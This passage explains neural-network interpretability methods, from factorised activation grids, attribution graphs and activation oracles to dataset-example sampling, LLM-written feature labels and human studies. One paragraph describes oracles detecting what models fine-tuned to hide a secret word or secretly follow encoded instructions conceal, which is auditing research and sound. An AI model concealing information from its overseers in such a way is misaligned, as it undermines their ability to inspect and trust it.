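To keep both the "what" and the "where" without showing every neuron, the same article uses non-negative matrix factorisation. If *A* is the table of activations, the algorithm looks for two smaller tables, *W* and *H*, that make

Σ (*A* − *WH*)²

as small as possible, with no negative entries. Each row of *H* is a group of channels, and each column of *W* shows where one group is active. The user chooses the number of groups. With two groups, the invented table factorises exactly:

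- group 1 = (2, 1, 0), which is ears with some texture
- group 2 = (0, 1, 3), which is grass with some texture

| Position | Weight of group 1 | Weight of group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Top left | 3 | 0 |
| Top right | 2 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 1 | 1 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 2 |

The bottom left, for instance, is 1 × (2, 1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1, 3) = (2, 2, 3). A viewer now has two groups to look at, a dog and a lawn, each with its own icon and heat map. The two small tables hold 14 numbers, more than the original 12, but six groups for mixed4c would approximate the activations with 4,248 numbers instead of 100,352. Factorising the attributions instead of the activations gives groups that account for the network's answer rather than for everything it detected.

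The groups describe which channels occurred together in this photograph, and that changes from one photograph to the next. Suppose a second photograph contains a plain woollen rug with the activations (0, 4, 0). In the first photograph, texture always appeared with ears or grass, so neither group consists of texture alone. The best available mixture is about 0.73 of group 1 and 0.33 of group 2, or (1.5, 1.1, 1.0). This mixture includes ears and grass that aren't there and misses nearly three quarters of the texture. A new factorisation would give the rug its own group, but "group 1" would then mean different things in the two photographs.

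### Attribution graphs for one prompt

In a language model, tokens take the place of positions, and learned features usually take the place of channels. A per-token feature list is a semantic dictionary that labels features with words instead of icons. It gives each token's active features, sorted by activation. These lists are long too. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) reports an average of 88 active features per token for a small 18-layer model and 235 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The lists also don't show which features influenced which others.

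Ameisen and colleagues add these connections with a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder. Each of its features takes the model's running vector at one layer as input. Together, the features approximate the output of the MLPs, the parts of the model that process each token separately, rather than reconstructing the input vector as an autoencoder does. The method leaves the attention layers, which move information between tokens, unchanged.

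A program then draws an attribution graph for one prompt. Its nodes are the input tokens, the features active at each token, the likely output tokens, and errors, meaning whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. Each edge measures the direct effect of one node on another, calculated as the source's activation multiplied by a weight. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and its weight to a "say Austin" feature is 0.5, the edge is 2. The edges into "say Austin" add up to its activation before a threshold sets small values to zero. This works because the method fixes the attention patterns and the rescaling of the vectors at their values for this prompt, so another prompt needs a new graph.

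Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Pruning removes the nodes and edges with little influence on the output, and researchers then merge similar nodes by hand. In one prompt, the model has to give the acronym of a "National Digital Analytics Group". Three features respond to "Digital" in different cases and contexts, but only the first letter matters for the acronym, so researchers merge them into one box. Like the factorised groups of a photograph, these boxes are made for one input and may not suit others.

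The reported coverage depends on the measure. On prompts that the original 18-layer model completed correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence, replacing the MLPs outright with the transcoder leaves the most likely next token unchanged in about 50 per cent of cases. The graphs match the original output exactly, but only because error nodes, which nobody can interpret, make up the difference. In one representative graph, 80 per cent of the input to the important nodes came from features or tokens rather than errors. A stricter measure, the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the input tokens, was 61 per cent. Pruning lowers the coverage further. For another acronym prompt, a graph with 236 nodes scored 0.87 on the more lenient measure, one with 55 nodes 0.70 and one with 27 nodes 0.58.

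Attribution graphs don't show how attention patterns arise, which is sometimes the whole explanation for a model's answer. When a multiple-choice question asks which year the Second World War ended, Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses option B, 1945. The graph traces the answer to the letter B in the question but doesn't show how the model picked 1945. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues extended the graphs to cover attention patterns in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025). Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues estimate in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) that the original graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

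Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced *circuit-tracer*, a public library that makes attribution graphs for several open models. Neuronpedia hosts an interactive viewer for the graphs. The library also lets users set a feature to a chosen value and observe how the output changes.

### Models that describe an activation vector

According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), tools such as sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs "don't speak for themselves". Another approach is to train a language model to describe an activation vector in words. In 2024, Pan and colleagues introduced LatentQA, the task of answering ordinary questions about a model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models for this task on much more varied data.

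An activation oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model under study. Its prompt contains a layer number, a placeholder for each saved vector and a question, such as whether a review is positive. At each placeholder, the program adds the saved vector *v* to the oracle's own vector *h*:

*h*′ = *h* + |*h*| · *v* / |*v*|

Dividing by |*v*| lets the oracle accept vectors of any magnitude, but it leaves the oracle with only the vector's direction. An activation grid preserves the magnitude in the size of its icons.

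The training set had about a million examples of three kinds: questions about an assistant's instructions, yes-or-no questions about texts, and predicting the tokens before or after the passage the vectors came from. Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models fine-tuned to keep secrets. In the Taboo test, a model gives hints about a word but never states it. The oracle identified the word in 21 per cent of cases, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. In another test, where models followed encoded instructions without revealing them, the oracle scored 59 per cent, compared with 52 per cent.

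An oracle can score well by reconstructing the text from the vectors and answering from that, in which case reading the text would have been easier. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls this text inversion and gives it as one reason why oracles are hard to evaluate. To guard against it, the PersonaQA test uses a model fine-tuned on facts about invented people. Researchers give the model only a name and ask the oracle for, say, that person's favourite food. Accuracy on open models rose from about 5 per cent without oracle training to about 14 per cent with it, and it was 35 per cent for Claude Haiku 3.5. The oracles therefore recover some knowledge that is absent from the text, though not much. The fine-tuned models may partly explain the low accuracy, because they answered over 80 per cent of open questions correctly but did little better than chance when the questions were rephrased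 as yes-or-no. The oracles also never learned to express uncertainty, so they often give a wrong answer where they should give none.

Most oracles explain only the model they were made from. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) instead uses one shared decoder for several models, with a small adapter that converts each model's vectors.

Oracles also need training questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by training two models together. A verbaliser describes the vector *h*, and a reconstructor has to recover it from the description alone. The standard prompt, reproduced in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), asks the verbaliser for two or three snippets of text. If *ĥ* is the reconstruction and *h̄* is the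 average vector, the score is the fraction of variance explained,

1 − (mean of |*h* − *ĥ*|²) / (mean of |*h* − *h̄*|²).

The score is 0 for always guessing the average and 1 for a perfect reconstruction. The two models first learn from Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each token, which brings their score to 0.3 or 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

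A description with a high score can still be false. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested four autoencoders that Anthropic had released. In one check, a language model answered questions using only the descriptions. Another check compared every claim in the descriptions with the source text.

| Model explained | Questions about the text answered correctly | True continuation picked from ten | Claims unsupported or contradicted by the text |
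|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79% | 98% | 93% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 85% | 97% | 83% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 86% | 98% | 76% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83% | 99% | 76% |

The descriptions are thus informative but mostly unsupported. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues explain that a description of a text about a historical dynasty may name a king whom the text never mentions. The name is false, but the reconstructor can still use it to identify the dynasty. When Lek and colleagues retrained autoencoders for three models, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved.

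They also show that true information can fail to improve the score. For example, if four vectors of length 1, pointing left, right, up and down, are equally likely, the description "horizontal" rules out two of them, but the average of the remaining two is still zero. The smallest expected squared error for a reconstruction of length 1 is 2 − 2|*μ*|, where *μ* is the average of the possible vectors, so it is 2 with or without the description. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, trains the reconstructor to remove noise from a vector using the description, and "horizontal" then improves the score. In their tests, Flow-NLA kept most of the gain in usefulness, and unsupported claims grew more slowly.

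The last column of the table measures agreement with the text, not with the model's computation, so a correct description of a rhyme the model has planned but not yet written could count as unsupported. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested such a case while Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". The description of the model's activations mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activations. The model then switched to a rhyme with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

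### Labels from other inputs

Nearly all these views show one input, but interpreting them depends on other inputs. A semantic dictionary assumes that a channel means the same thing in every photograph and that its icon captures this meaning. If the icon for a polysemantic unit shows a cat, that icon will appear even when a photograph of a car activates the unit. Similarly, people or programs label the features in an attribution graph after looking at other texts.

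These labels can be wrong in ways that a single prompt doesn't show. Ameisen and colleagues first thought that one feature detected sums ending in 5, but it responded to additions of a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9. Both labels fit 36 + 59, but only the "sums ending in 5" label fits 27 + 48.

Trained explainers also depend on many examples, because they learn their vocabulary from a large collection of activation vectors. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) counts it as an advantage that their descriptions can be read without inspecting top-activating examples. But a reader who doubts a feature label can compare it with the passages behind it, and can't do the same with examples that are stored only in an explainer's weights. Of the views described here, the heat maps of activations and factorised groups depend least on other examples. They show which patches go together without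 any label, but they don't show what the patches have in common.

### From one input to others

The main objection to all these views is that one input can't show what is typical. Defenders of attribution graphs can reply that a mechanism found on one prompt is a hypothesis, which researchers can test by first intervening in the model and then trying more prompts.

Lindsey and colleagues graphed how features in Claude 3.5 Haiku influence one another on a prompt that asks for the capital of the state that Dallas is in. The model correctly answers "Austin", and the graph suggests that the model first gets from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features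 from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

This is good evidence that the intermediate step exists, because a description that merely accompanied the real mechanism would not predict which capital the model outputs. The agreement between features is weaker evidence, because the way Lindsey and colleagues intervene guarantees some of it. They rely most on changes in the output. More generally, Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the influence a graph assigns to one feature on another and the measured effect of removing the first feature. Predictions were reasonably good a few layers after an intervention and much worse many layers later.

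Intervening on one prompt shows that a mechanism operates there, but not how often it operates on other prompts. Ameisen and colleagues could check every case for the addition of two numbers from 0 to 99. They plotted each relevant feature's response to all 10,000 sums and found that the structure they had seen for 36 + 59 was part of a general one. Few tasks have a set of inputs small enough to check completely. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned rhyme word in only about half of the poems they examined, and they can't tell whether the model doesn't always plan or the transcoder missed some of the words.

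Looking for the same feature on other prompts can also make a mechanism seem rarer than it is. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all twelve. The model may use a shared mechanism that the transcoder splits among many specialised features. If so, a researcher has to compare groups of features. The LessWrong post *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* proposes finding such groups by taking features from one prompt's graph, measuring their activations on prompts that keep the concept but vary the context, and comparing the patterns.

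Even many successful checks don't show how common a mechanism is unless the prompts are a fair sample of the inputs in question. Lindsey and colleagues chose their case studies from the prompts on which the method worked, and describe them as "existence proofs".

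## Sets of dataset examples for one unit

To see what is typical of a unit, researchers run the network on thousands or millions of inputs, sort the inputs by the unit's activation and look at several of them together. For text, they usually rank each passage by the unit's highest activation on any token in it. Viewers' conclusions depend heavily on which part of the sorted list they see.

### Top-k and quantile sampling

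Take an invented unit in an image network and a dataset of only ten photographs.

| Photograph | Activation |
|---|---|
| Labrador | 9.4 |
| Spaniel | 9.0 |
| Poodle | 8.7 |
| Hatchback | 5.6 |
| Taxi | 5.2 |
| Estate car | 4.9 |
| Sports car | 4.5 |
| Bowl of fruit | 0.4 |
| Lighthouse | 0.1 |
| Bookshelf | 0.0 |

Top-*k* sampling displays the *k* inputs with the highest activations. With *k* = 3, the viewer sees three breeds of dog and reasonably concludes that the unit detects dogs. The sample omits the four cars, which account for 42 per cent of the unit's total activation. A slightly larger *k* would include the hatchback, but only because the dataset is tiny. If a million photographs followed the same pattern, about 300,000 dogs would rank above the first car.

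Quantile sampling splits the sorted list into groups and draws from each one. If we split this list after the third and seventh photographs, we might draw the spaniel, the taxi and the lighthouse. From these, the viewer learns that the unit responds to more than dogs and hardly at all to lighthouses. But with only one spaniel, the viewer can't tell whether the unit responds to spaniels, to dogs or to pets in general, which was fairly clear from the three dogs.

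The groups can hold equal numbers of inputs or cover equal ranges of activation, and the difference is large for real units. Suppose a feature fires 1,000 times in a dataset, with 900 activations below 2, 90 between 2 and 8, and 10 above 8. If the inputs are split into ten groups of 100, nine groups contain only activations below 2, and a random example from the last group has a one in ten chance of being above 8. Equal ranges put the strong activations in their own group, but make them look far more common than they are.

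Weaker activations are worth showing only if they matter to the network. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) argues that they do, because a neuron's effect on the output is spread quite evenly across all inputs. It replaces the single label with a weighted sum of concepts. For the invented unit, the sum could be 9 × dog + 5 × car, which comes within 0.6 of every activation in the table.

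### Feature pages

Researchers who study sparse autoencoders usually put several kinds of sample on one page per feature. Anthropic published such pages with *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), which examined a very small language model, and *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), which examined Claude 3 Sonnet. Neuronpedia now hosts similar pages for many open models. A typical page has four parts:

- the top examples, with the tokens that activated the feature highlighted
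- a histogram of how often the feature fired at each strength, without the zeros
- further examples from each of several ranges of activation
- the tokens that the feature promotes and suppresses, calculated from the weights

The histogram and the examples are most useful together. A histogram for the invented unit would have one hump near 9 and another near 5. The second hump gives the viewer a reason to look at the examples around 5, but only the examples show that this hump comes from cars. Some polysemantic units are harder to spot. If dogs and cars both produced activations between 4 and 9, the histogram would have a single broad hump, and the viewer would have to notice that the examples in each range were mixed.

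A page can only draw on text in which the feature fired, so the choice of text and the length of the passages affect how many features have any examples. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) studied autoencoders with about 131,000 features for Google's Gemma 2 9B. They ran the model on 10 million tokens from RedPajama, a large collection of web text, in passages of 256 tokens. On average, 15 per cent of the features in a layer never fired. That fell to 5 per cent with passages of 1,024 tokens, and to 1 per cent with a dataset closer to the autoencoders' training data, even in short passages. A feature with a blank page may therefore still fire on other text.

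### One direction on four datasets

A full page of examples can also mislead, because a unit may show one clear pattern on one dataset and a different one on another. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found this in BERT, a Google language model that turns sentences into vectors. They looked at the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in its last layer. The top questions from the website Quora were about the meaning of songs, the top sentences from Wikipedia began with dates, and the top sentences from novels described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

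To find out how common this was, they collected 624,712 sentences from four datasets: the Quora questions, two samples of Wikipedia and the novels. They represented each sentence by the 768 numbers that BERT's last layer produces for a special token at the start. Two annotators then looked at each set of ten sentences and noted any property that several of the sentences shared. Some sets contained the sentences with the highest activations for a neuron, some those furthest along a random direction, and some sentences chosen at random. The annotators knew which dataset a set came from but not how its sentences had been chosen.

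| How the ten sentences were chosen | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed | Average number of sentences fitting a pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest for one of 25 neurons | 80% | 8% | 6.80 |
| Highest for one of 33 random directions | 82% | 18% | 6.89 |
| One of 29 random sets | 14% | 38% | 5.05 |

The patterns among top sentences were real, but they changed between datasets. A neuron had on average 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets. Random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, so a clear pattern in the top ten sentences is weak evidence that a direction has a special role in the model.

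Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes. The first is that each dataset covers only a small part of the language. A simple classifier could identify a sentence's dataset from its vector with high accuracy, so the datasets occupy different regions of the vector space. The second is that BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the sentences at the far end of any direction tend to be neighbours. Similarly, the easternmost towns of Norway resemble one another, and so do those of Brazil, but the two groups have little in common, and a reader couldn't learn what "east" means from either.

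To test the second cause, they measured how much two sets of distances overlap: those among a direction's top sentences, and those between the top sentences and their nearest neighbours. The overlap averaged 0.026 for directions with a pattern and 0.010 for those without, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. They conclude that the patterns arise mainly from local clusters. But both averages are small on a scale from 0 to 1, so they are better evidence that clusters contribute to the patterns than that clusters are the main cause.

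The third cause is that people see patterns where there are none. One annotator reported 0.56 patterns per direction and another 1.6. Bolukbasi and colleagues also checked whether a few unusual sentences caused the illusion. The 1 per cent of Quora sentences furthest from the others filled 48 per cent of the places in the top-ten lists, and one question about a rap lyric appeared in the lists of 56 neurons. But the illusion remained when they removed the most distant 1 per cent, and even 10 per cent, of sentences.

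BERT has some directions with a stable meaning. For each neuron, the researchers divided the sentences into five groups by activation and checked whether the frequency of a given token rose or fell steadily from group to group. Within a single dataset, this happened for 23 to 30 per cent of neuron–token pairs, compared with 1.7 per cent by chance. It happened in all four datasets for only 1.9 per cent of pairs, but that is still far more than chance would produce. A list of the ten top sentences is a poor way to find such directions, because the sentences usually have other things in common.

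The study covered one model, whole sentences and a few dozen directions. Sparse autoencoder features might be more stable. Paulo and colleagues found them about equally interpretable on two text collections. This doesn't rule out the illusion, since BERT's neurons also looked interpretable on most of the datasets, but in a different way on each. A stricter test would be to write a feature's label using one collection and check it on another, in line with Bolukbasi and colleagues' advice to use several datasets.

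### Prototypes and criticism

Even with a suitable dataset, the program still has to select which inputs to show. Quantile sampling spreads them over the range of activations, but two unlike inputs can have the same activation, so another approach is to choose inputs that differ in content. *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016) introduces one such method, MMD-critic, for summarising datasets. It selects typical examples, called prototypes, and then adds criticisms, which are examples that the prototypes represent badly.

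The method needs a kernel, a function *k*(*x*, *y*) that is large when two examples are similar. It measures how well a set of prototypes *z* represents the data *x* by the squared maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD² = mean *k*(*x*, *x*′) − 2 · mean *k*(*x*, *z*) + mean *k*(*z*, *z*′)

Each mean runs over all pairs of the kind shown. The middle term rewards prototypes that resemble many examples, and the last one penalises prototypes that resemble one another. The program starts with no prototypes and repeatedly adds the one that lowers the discrepancy most. It then compares how similar each example is to the data and to the prototypes:

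*w*(*x*) = mean *k*(*x*, data) − mean *k*(*x*, prototypes)

The examples for which *w* is furthest from zero become the criticism. An additional term keeps them from all being alike.

One could apply this to a unit by using the inputs that excite it as the data. Suppose these are nine dogs, nine cars and two spoons with a fur-like texture, and let *k* be 1 for two things of the same kind and 0 otherwise. With one dog as the only prototype, the squared discrepancy is 0.515. Adding a second dog leaves it unchanged, but adding a car lowers it to 0.015, so the two prototypes are a dog and a car. *w* is then −0.05 for dogs and cars and 0.1 for spoons, so the program shows a spoon as a criticism. A viewer who had settled on "dogs and cars" would have to explain the spoon, and might realise that the unit responds to a texture. The top three inputs would probably not include a spoon.

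*ProtoDash* (Gurumoorthy et al., 2017) gives each prototype a weight and treats those with the lowest weights as the criticism. In the example, the dog and the car would each have a weight of 0.45 and the spoon 0.1. The weights also show the viewer how common each kind is.

In a pilot study, Kim and colleagues found that prototypes and criticisms helped people understand and reason about the data. The prototypes also worked well in a classifier that gives each new example the class of its nearest prototype. However, the people in the study were learning about a dataset, and predicting what a network's unit will do may be harder. The examples selected also depend on the kernel. A kernel that compares colours could treat a white dog in snow as unusual and never select the spoon.

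### Labels written by language models

People can't read the examples for every unit, because a single autoencoder may have millions of features. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, gave the task to GPT-4. GPT-4 first writes a short explanation of a neuron based on passages marked with the neuron's activations. It then simulates the neuron by predicting its activation on each token of some text, using only the text and the explanation. The explanation's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

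OpenAI published GPT-4's explanations for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. Over 1,000 of the explanations (about one in 300) scored at least 0.8. The vast majority scored poorly, and people wrote better explanations than GPT-4 did. OpenAI suggests that many neurons may be too polysemantic for a short explanation, or may represent something people have no word for.

A high score doesn't guarantee a complete explanation either. Paulo and colleagues report that researchers usually score labels on a mixture of top examples and random ones. Suppose the label for the invented unit is "dogs", and the simulator predicts 10 for every dog and 0 for everything else. The correlation is over 0.99 for the three dogs and the three photographs at the bottom of the table. Including the four cars lowers it only to 0.81, although the label misses most of the photographs that excite the unit.

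Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, applied two stricter tests to the GPT-2 XL explanations. In one, they checked whether a neuron fires on all the texts that refer to the concept and on no others. In the other, they intervened on the neuron to see whether it carries the concept to the rest of the model. Even the explanations with the highest GPT-4 confidence scores often failed the first test, and the neurons had little or no causal effect of the kind the explanations implied.

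### Choosing examples for the label

Paulo and colleagues adapted the procedure to sparse autoencoders and measured how the choice of examples affects the labels. Another model, Llama 3.1 70B, read 40 passages of 32 tokens for each feature and wrote a label. Simulation is expensive, so they introduced cheaper scores that treat a label as a yes-or-no test for whether the feature fires:

- In detection, a language model reads the label and several passages, and decides which passages activate the feature.
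- In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are highlighted, and the model decides whether they are the ones on which the feature fires.
- The embedding score uses a small model to turn the label and the passages into vectors. It is the probability that an activating passage is closer to the label than a non-activating one.

They tested each of more than 500 features on 100 passages that activated it, ten from each tenth of its range, and 100 passages that did not. The table gives the median scores. Guessing gives about 0.5 on each.

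| Examples used to write the label | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest activations only | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random activating passages | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Equal numbers from each quantile | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| 10 examples | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| 20 examples | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 40 examples | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| 60 examples | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| None (random label) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

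Showing 40 examples instead of 10 helps a little, but showing 60 doesn't help further, at least with this model as the reader. Sampling across the range improves fuzzing and detection scores but not the embedding score. These effects are small compared with the variation between features. With quantile sampling, for example, the middle half of the features had fuzzing scores between 0.69 and 0.87.

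The medians differ only slightly, but the scores for individual features can differ a lot. For one feature, the top examples led to a label about buffers, in the sense of things that separate or protect. Examples from the whole range also included "buff" and the television character Buffy, and the broader label they led to raised the fuzzing score from 0.80 to 0.95 and the detection score from 0.74 to 0.93. For another feature, the top examples led to a label about food and leftovers, which scored 0.89 on both measures. With examples from the whole range, the model missed the pattern and wrote a vague label about prepositions, articles and possessive words, which scored 0.57 and 0.54, barely better than guessing.

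Labels from top examples are more specific and better at excluding passages that don't activate the feature, but they miss more of the weak activations. Sampling from the whole range produces labels that cover more activations but can be too broad to be useful, so neither method is best for every feature. The scoring somewhat favours whole-range sampling because it weights each tenth of the range equally. A researcher who only cares about strong activations might reasonably prefer labels from top examples.

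Scores depended more on what the label described than on who or what wrote it. Labels by Llama 3.1 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and people had almost the same fuzzing and detection scores, although the human labels did best in simulation. Labels by a smaller, 8-billion-parameter Llama model did worse. The median fuzzing score was 0.76 for Gemma's autoencoder features but only 0.62 for its neurons, even when the researchers counted only the 32 most active neurons on each token.

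Labels have also become cheaper. In 2024, EleutherAI, the research group that developed this software, estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 with earlier methods.

### What the scores miss

Paulo and colleagues compared the scores with human ratings of how well 81 labels fitted the passages. Fuzzing had the highest rank correlation with the ratings, at 0.69, followed by simulation at 0.60 and detection at 0.59. The embedding score's correlation was only 0.32, so it is mainly useful for a quick first check.

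A label can also score high on one test and low on another, so a single score can hide a weakness. One feature, labelled "verbs that link a subject to additional information", activated mostly on words such as "is" in technical explanations. The label scored 0.90 in fuzzing, since the scorer could recognise the highlighted verbs. It scored 0.43 in detection, because such verbs occur in almost every passage and the label doesn't describe the kind of passage in which the feature fires.

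All these tests can give a high score to a label that is too broad. Suppose a feature fires on "bank" only when the word refers to the side of a river, but its label is "the word bank". Random passages rarely contain "bank", so a scorer using the label correctly rejects nearly all of them, and the label scores well. Only passages about money would expose the mistake. Fuzzing on Neuronpedia has the same weakness, because it highlights random tokens in the non-activating passages. Paulo and colleagues suggest testing a label on passages that activate similar features, and cite earlier work in which many labels failed to distinguish such features.

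According to *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), most human evaluations check only whether an explanation fits the inputs with the highest activations. This measures recall, the share of those inputs that the explanation covers, so it can't penalise an explanation for being too broad. If the top three inputs were all dogs, "dogs", "animals" and "things with legs" would all get full marks.

Some features also can't be understood from short passages. A feature that depends on something several paragraphs earlier will look random in 32-token windows, and readers can't tell from a low score whether the feature is meaningless or the window was too short.

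### Labels based on the output

All the labels so far describe when a feature fires. A researcher who wants to steer a model by setting a feature to a high value needs to know what the feature does. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) compared labels from top-activating examples with labels from two lists of tokens. The first list contained the tokens that a feature promotes or suppresses according to the weights. The second contained the tokens whose scores changed most when they amplified the feature in 32 random passages.

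They gave each label two tests. In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature according to its label and five that shouldn't, and the label passed if the first group had the higher average activation. In the output test, they amplified the feature while the model continued phrases such as "I think", and did the same with two other features. A second model then had to pick which of the three sets of texts matched the label, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

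Labels from top examples generally did better on the input test, and the other two kinds did better on the output test, often by a wide margin. Combining all three sources gave the best results overall. The tests are somewhat rough. The label "dogs" would pass the input test for the invented unit even though it omits cars, because five sentences about dogs would activate the unit more than five neutral ones. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also describe the output test as fairly noisy. Even the best labels for features of the MLP layers passed it only 45 to 50 per cent of the time, compared with about 66 per cent for features of the running vector.

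The two kinds of label can complement each other. One feature fired on text about competition in business and finance, and amplifying it made the model write about war. Together, the two labels suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest alone. The researchers compared both labels for 100 features by hand. The labels were similar in 41 cases, described different aspects that fitted together in 23, and had no clear connection in 13. In the other 23, the output label was a more general version of the input label.

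Output labels also helped activate "dead" features, those for which Neuronpedia had found no activating text. For 1,850 such features in Gemma 2 2B, the researchers generated sentences and random token sequences based on the features' output tokens. These inputs activated 62 per cent of the dead features of the running vector, but only 9 per cent of those in the MLP layers. In 73 per cent of the successful cases, a single token after the start-of-text marker was enough. This shows that many of these features can fire, but it is weaker evidence that they matter in ordinary text, which is rarely one token long.

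Paulo and colleagues found something similar with a score that measures how well a label describes the effect of an intervention. Some features with poor labels for their inputs had understandable effects. One of them made Gemma produce words connected with reputation, although the texts that activated it had no simple description. A poor input score may therefore mean only that the label describes what activates the feature instead of what the feature does. Output labels can also fail, because a list of tokens is unlikely to describe a feature that tracks, say, a word's position in the text.

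### Structured labels and agents

Free-text labels for the same feature may also differ in wording, and a vague phrase can fit almost anything. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) replaces free text with a structured language loosely modelled on the patterns programmers use to search text. These descriptions were about as accurate as free-text ones but shorter and more consistent, and in user studies they helped people form an accurate idea of what a feature does. Their fixed structure also allows a program to measure how complicated they are and compare the features of different layers.

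A label in any format still depends on the examples behind it, and in most systems a program chooses these before the language model runs. OpenAI improved its 2023 explanations by having GPT-4 suggest counterexamples and revise its explanation after seeing the real activations. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) extends this into a loop in which an agent proposes competing explanations for a feature, writes prompts to tell them apart, runs the model on those prompts and revises the explanations. For the invented unit, an agent choosing between "dogs" and "furry animals" could ask for photographs of cats, which the original ten don't include. It would find the cars only if one of its explanations gave it a reason to look for them.

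A second agent looks for features. It generates sets of prompts, links those with similar activations, and searches for features that separate one set from the others and have a coherent meaning. In tests on Gemma 2 models and on the neurons of transformers whose weights are mostly zero, the system found features specific to particular languages and others relevant to safety. Its explanations were better than labels written in one attempt, though some of that advantage may come from making several attempts. In Gur-Arieh and colleagues' comparison, writing several labels from the same kind of examples and keeping the best one also beat writing a single label on the input test, with no new experiments on the feature.

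## Experiments on how many examples help people

Language models can write and score labels for millions of units, but only experiments with people can show which displays help people. Most of these experiments use some version of a task in which participants see reference images for one unit and choose which of two new images excites it more. Guessing gives 50 per cent, so a higher score means that participants found useful information somewhere on the screen, but not necessarily that they understood the unit.

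### None, one or nine reference images

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues designed this task to find out how useful synthesised images are (*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, 2020). They tested channels of InceptionV1 and measured a channel's response to an image as its average activation over all positions. The images with the highest activations appeared on one side of the screen and those with the lowest on the other. The two test images, always photographs, appeared in the middle. With no time limit, participants chose one of the two, rated their confidence from 1 to 3 and then learned whether they were right.

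Experiment I had ten participants, all familiar with convolutional networks. It used 45 channels, 36 drawn at random and nine that the researchers picked because they looked easy to interpret. Participants saw nine strongly activating and nine weakly activating reference images, either all synthetic or all photographs, or they saw no references. Without references, they scored close to chance. They scored 82 per cent with synthetic images and 92 per cent with photographs, which the researchers had included only as a simple baseline. Participants were also more confident with photographs than with synthetic images, and their correct answers were about 3.7 seconds faster.

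Experiment II varied the number of reference images. It had 23 participants, ten of them experts, and covered 80 channels. Participants saw one or nine strongly activating images, with or without the same number of weakly activating ones.

| Reference images | Photographs | Synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| None (Experiment I) | close to 50% | close to 50% |
| One strong (Experiment II) | 73% | 64% |
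| Nine strong and nine weak (Experiment II) | 91% | 72% |
| Nine strong and nine weak (Experiment I) | 92% | 82% |

The margins of error are between 2 and 5 points either way, and the paper's abstract gives 65 instead of 64 per cent for one synthetic image. A correction for guessing makes the differences easier to read. Suppose participants know the answer on a share *k* of the trials and guess on the rest. Their accuracy is then

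*k* + (1 − *k*)/2,

so *k* is twice the accuracy minus 1. By this measure, one photograph is enough to settle 46 per cent of the trials, and the full set of 18 settles 82 per cent. For synthetic images the share rises only from 28 to 44 per cent. One possible reason is that nine photographs have different backgrounds, lighting and subjects, so a viewer can discount whatever they don't share. Synthetic images of one channel have much more in common, including the odd look that the method gives them.

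Showing more strong images tended to raise accuracy, and so did adding weak ones. The study doesn't show where the benefit levels off, because it didn't test any number of images between one and nine or above nine. In pilot experiments, participants preferred nine reference images to four.

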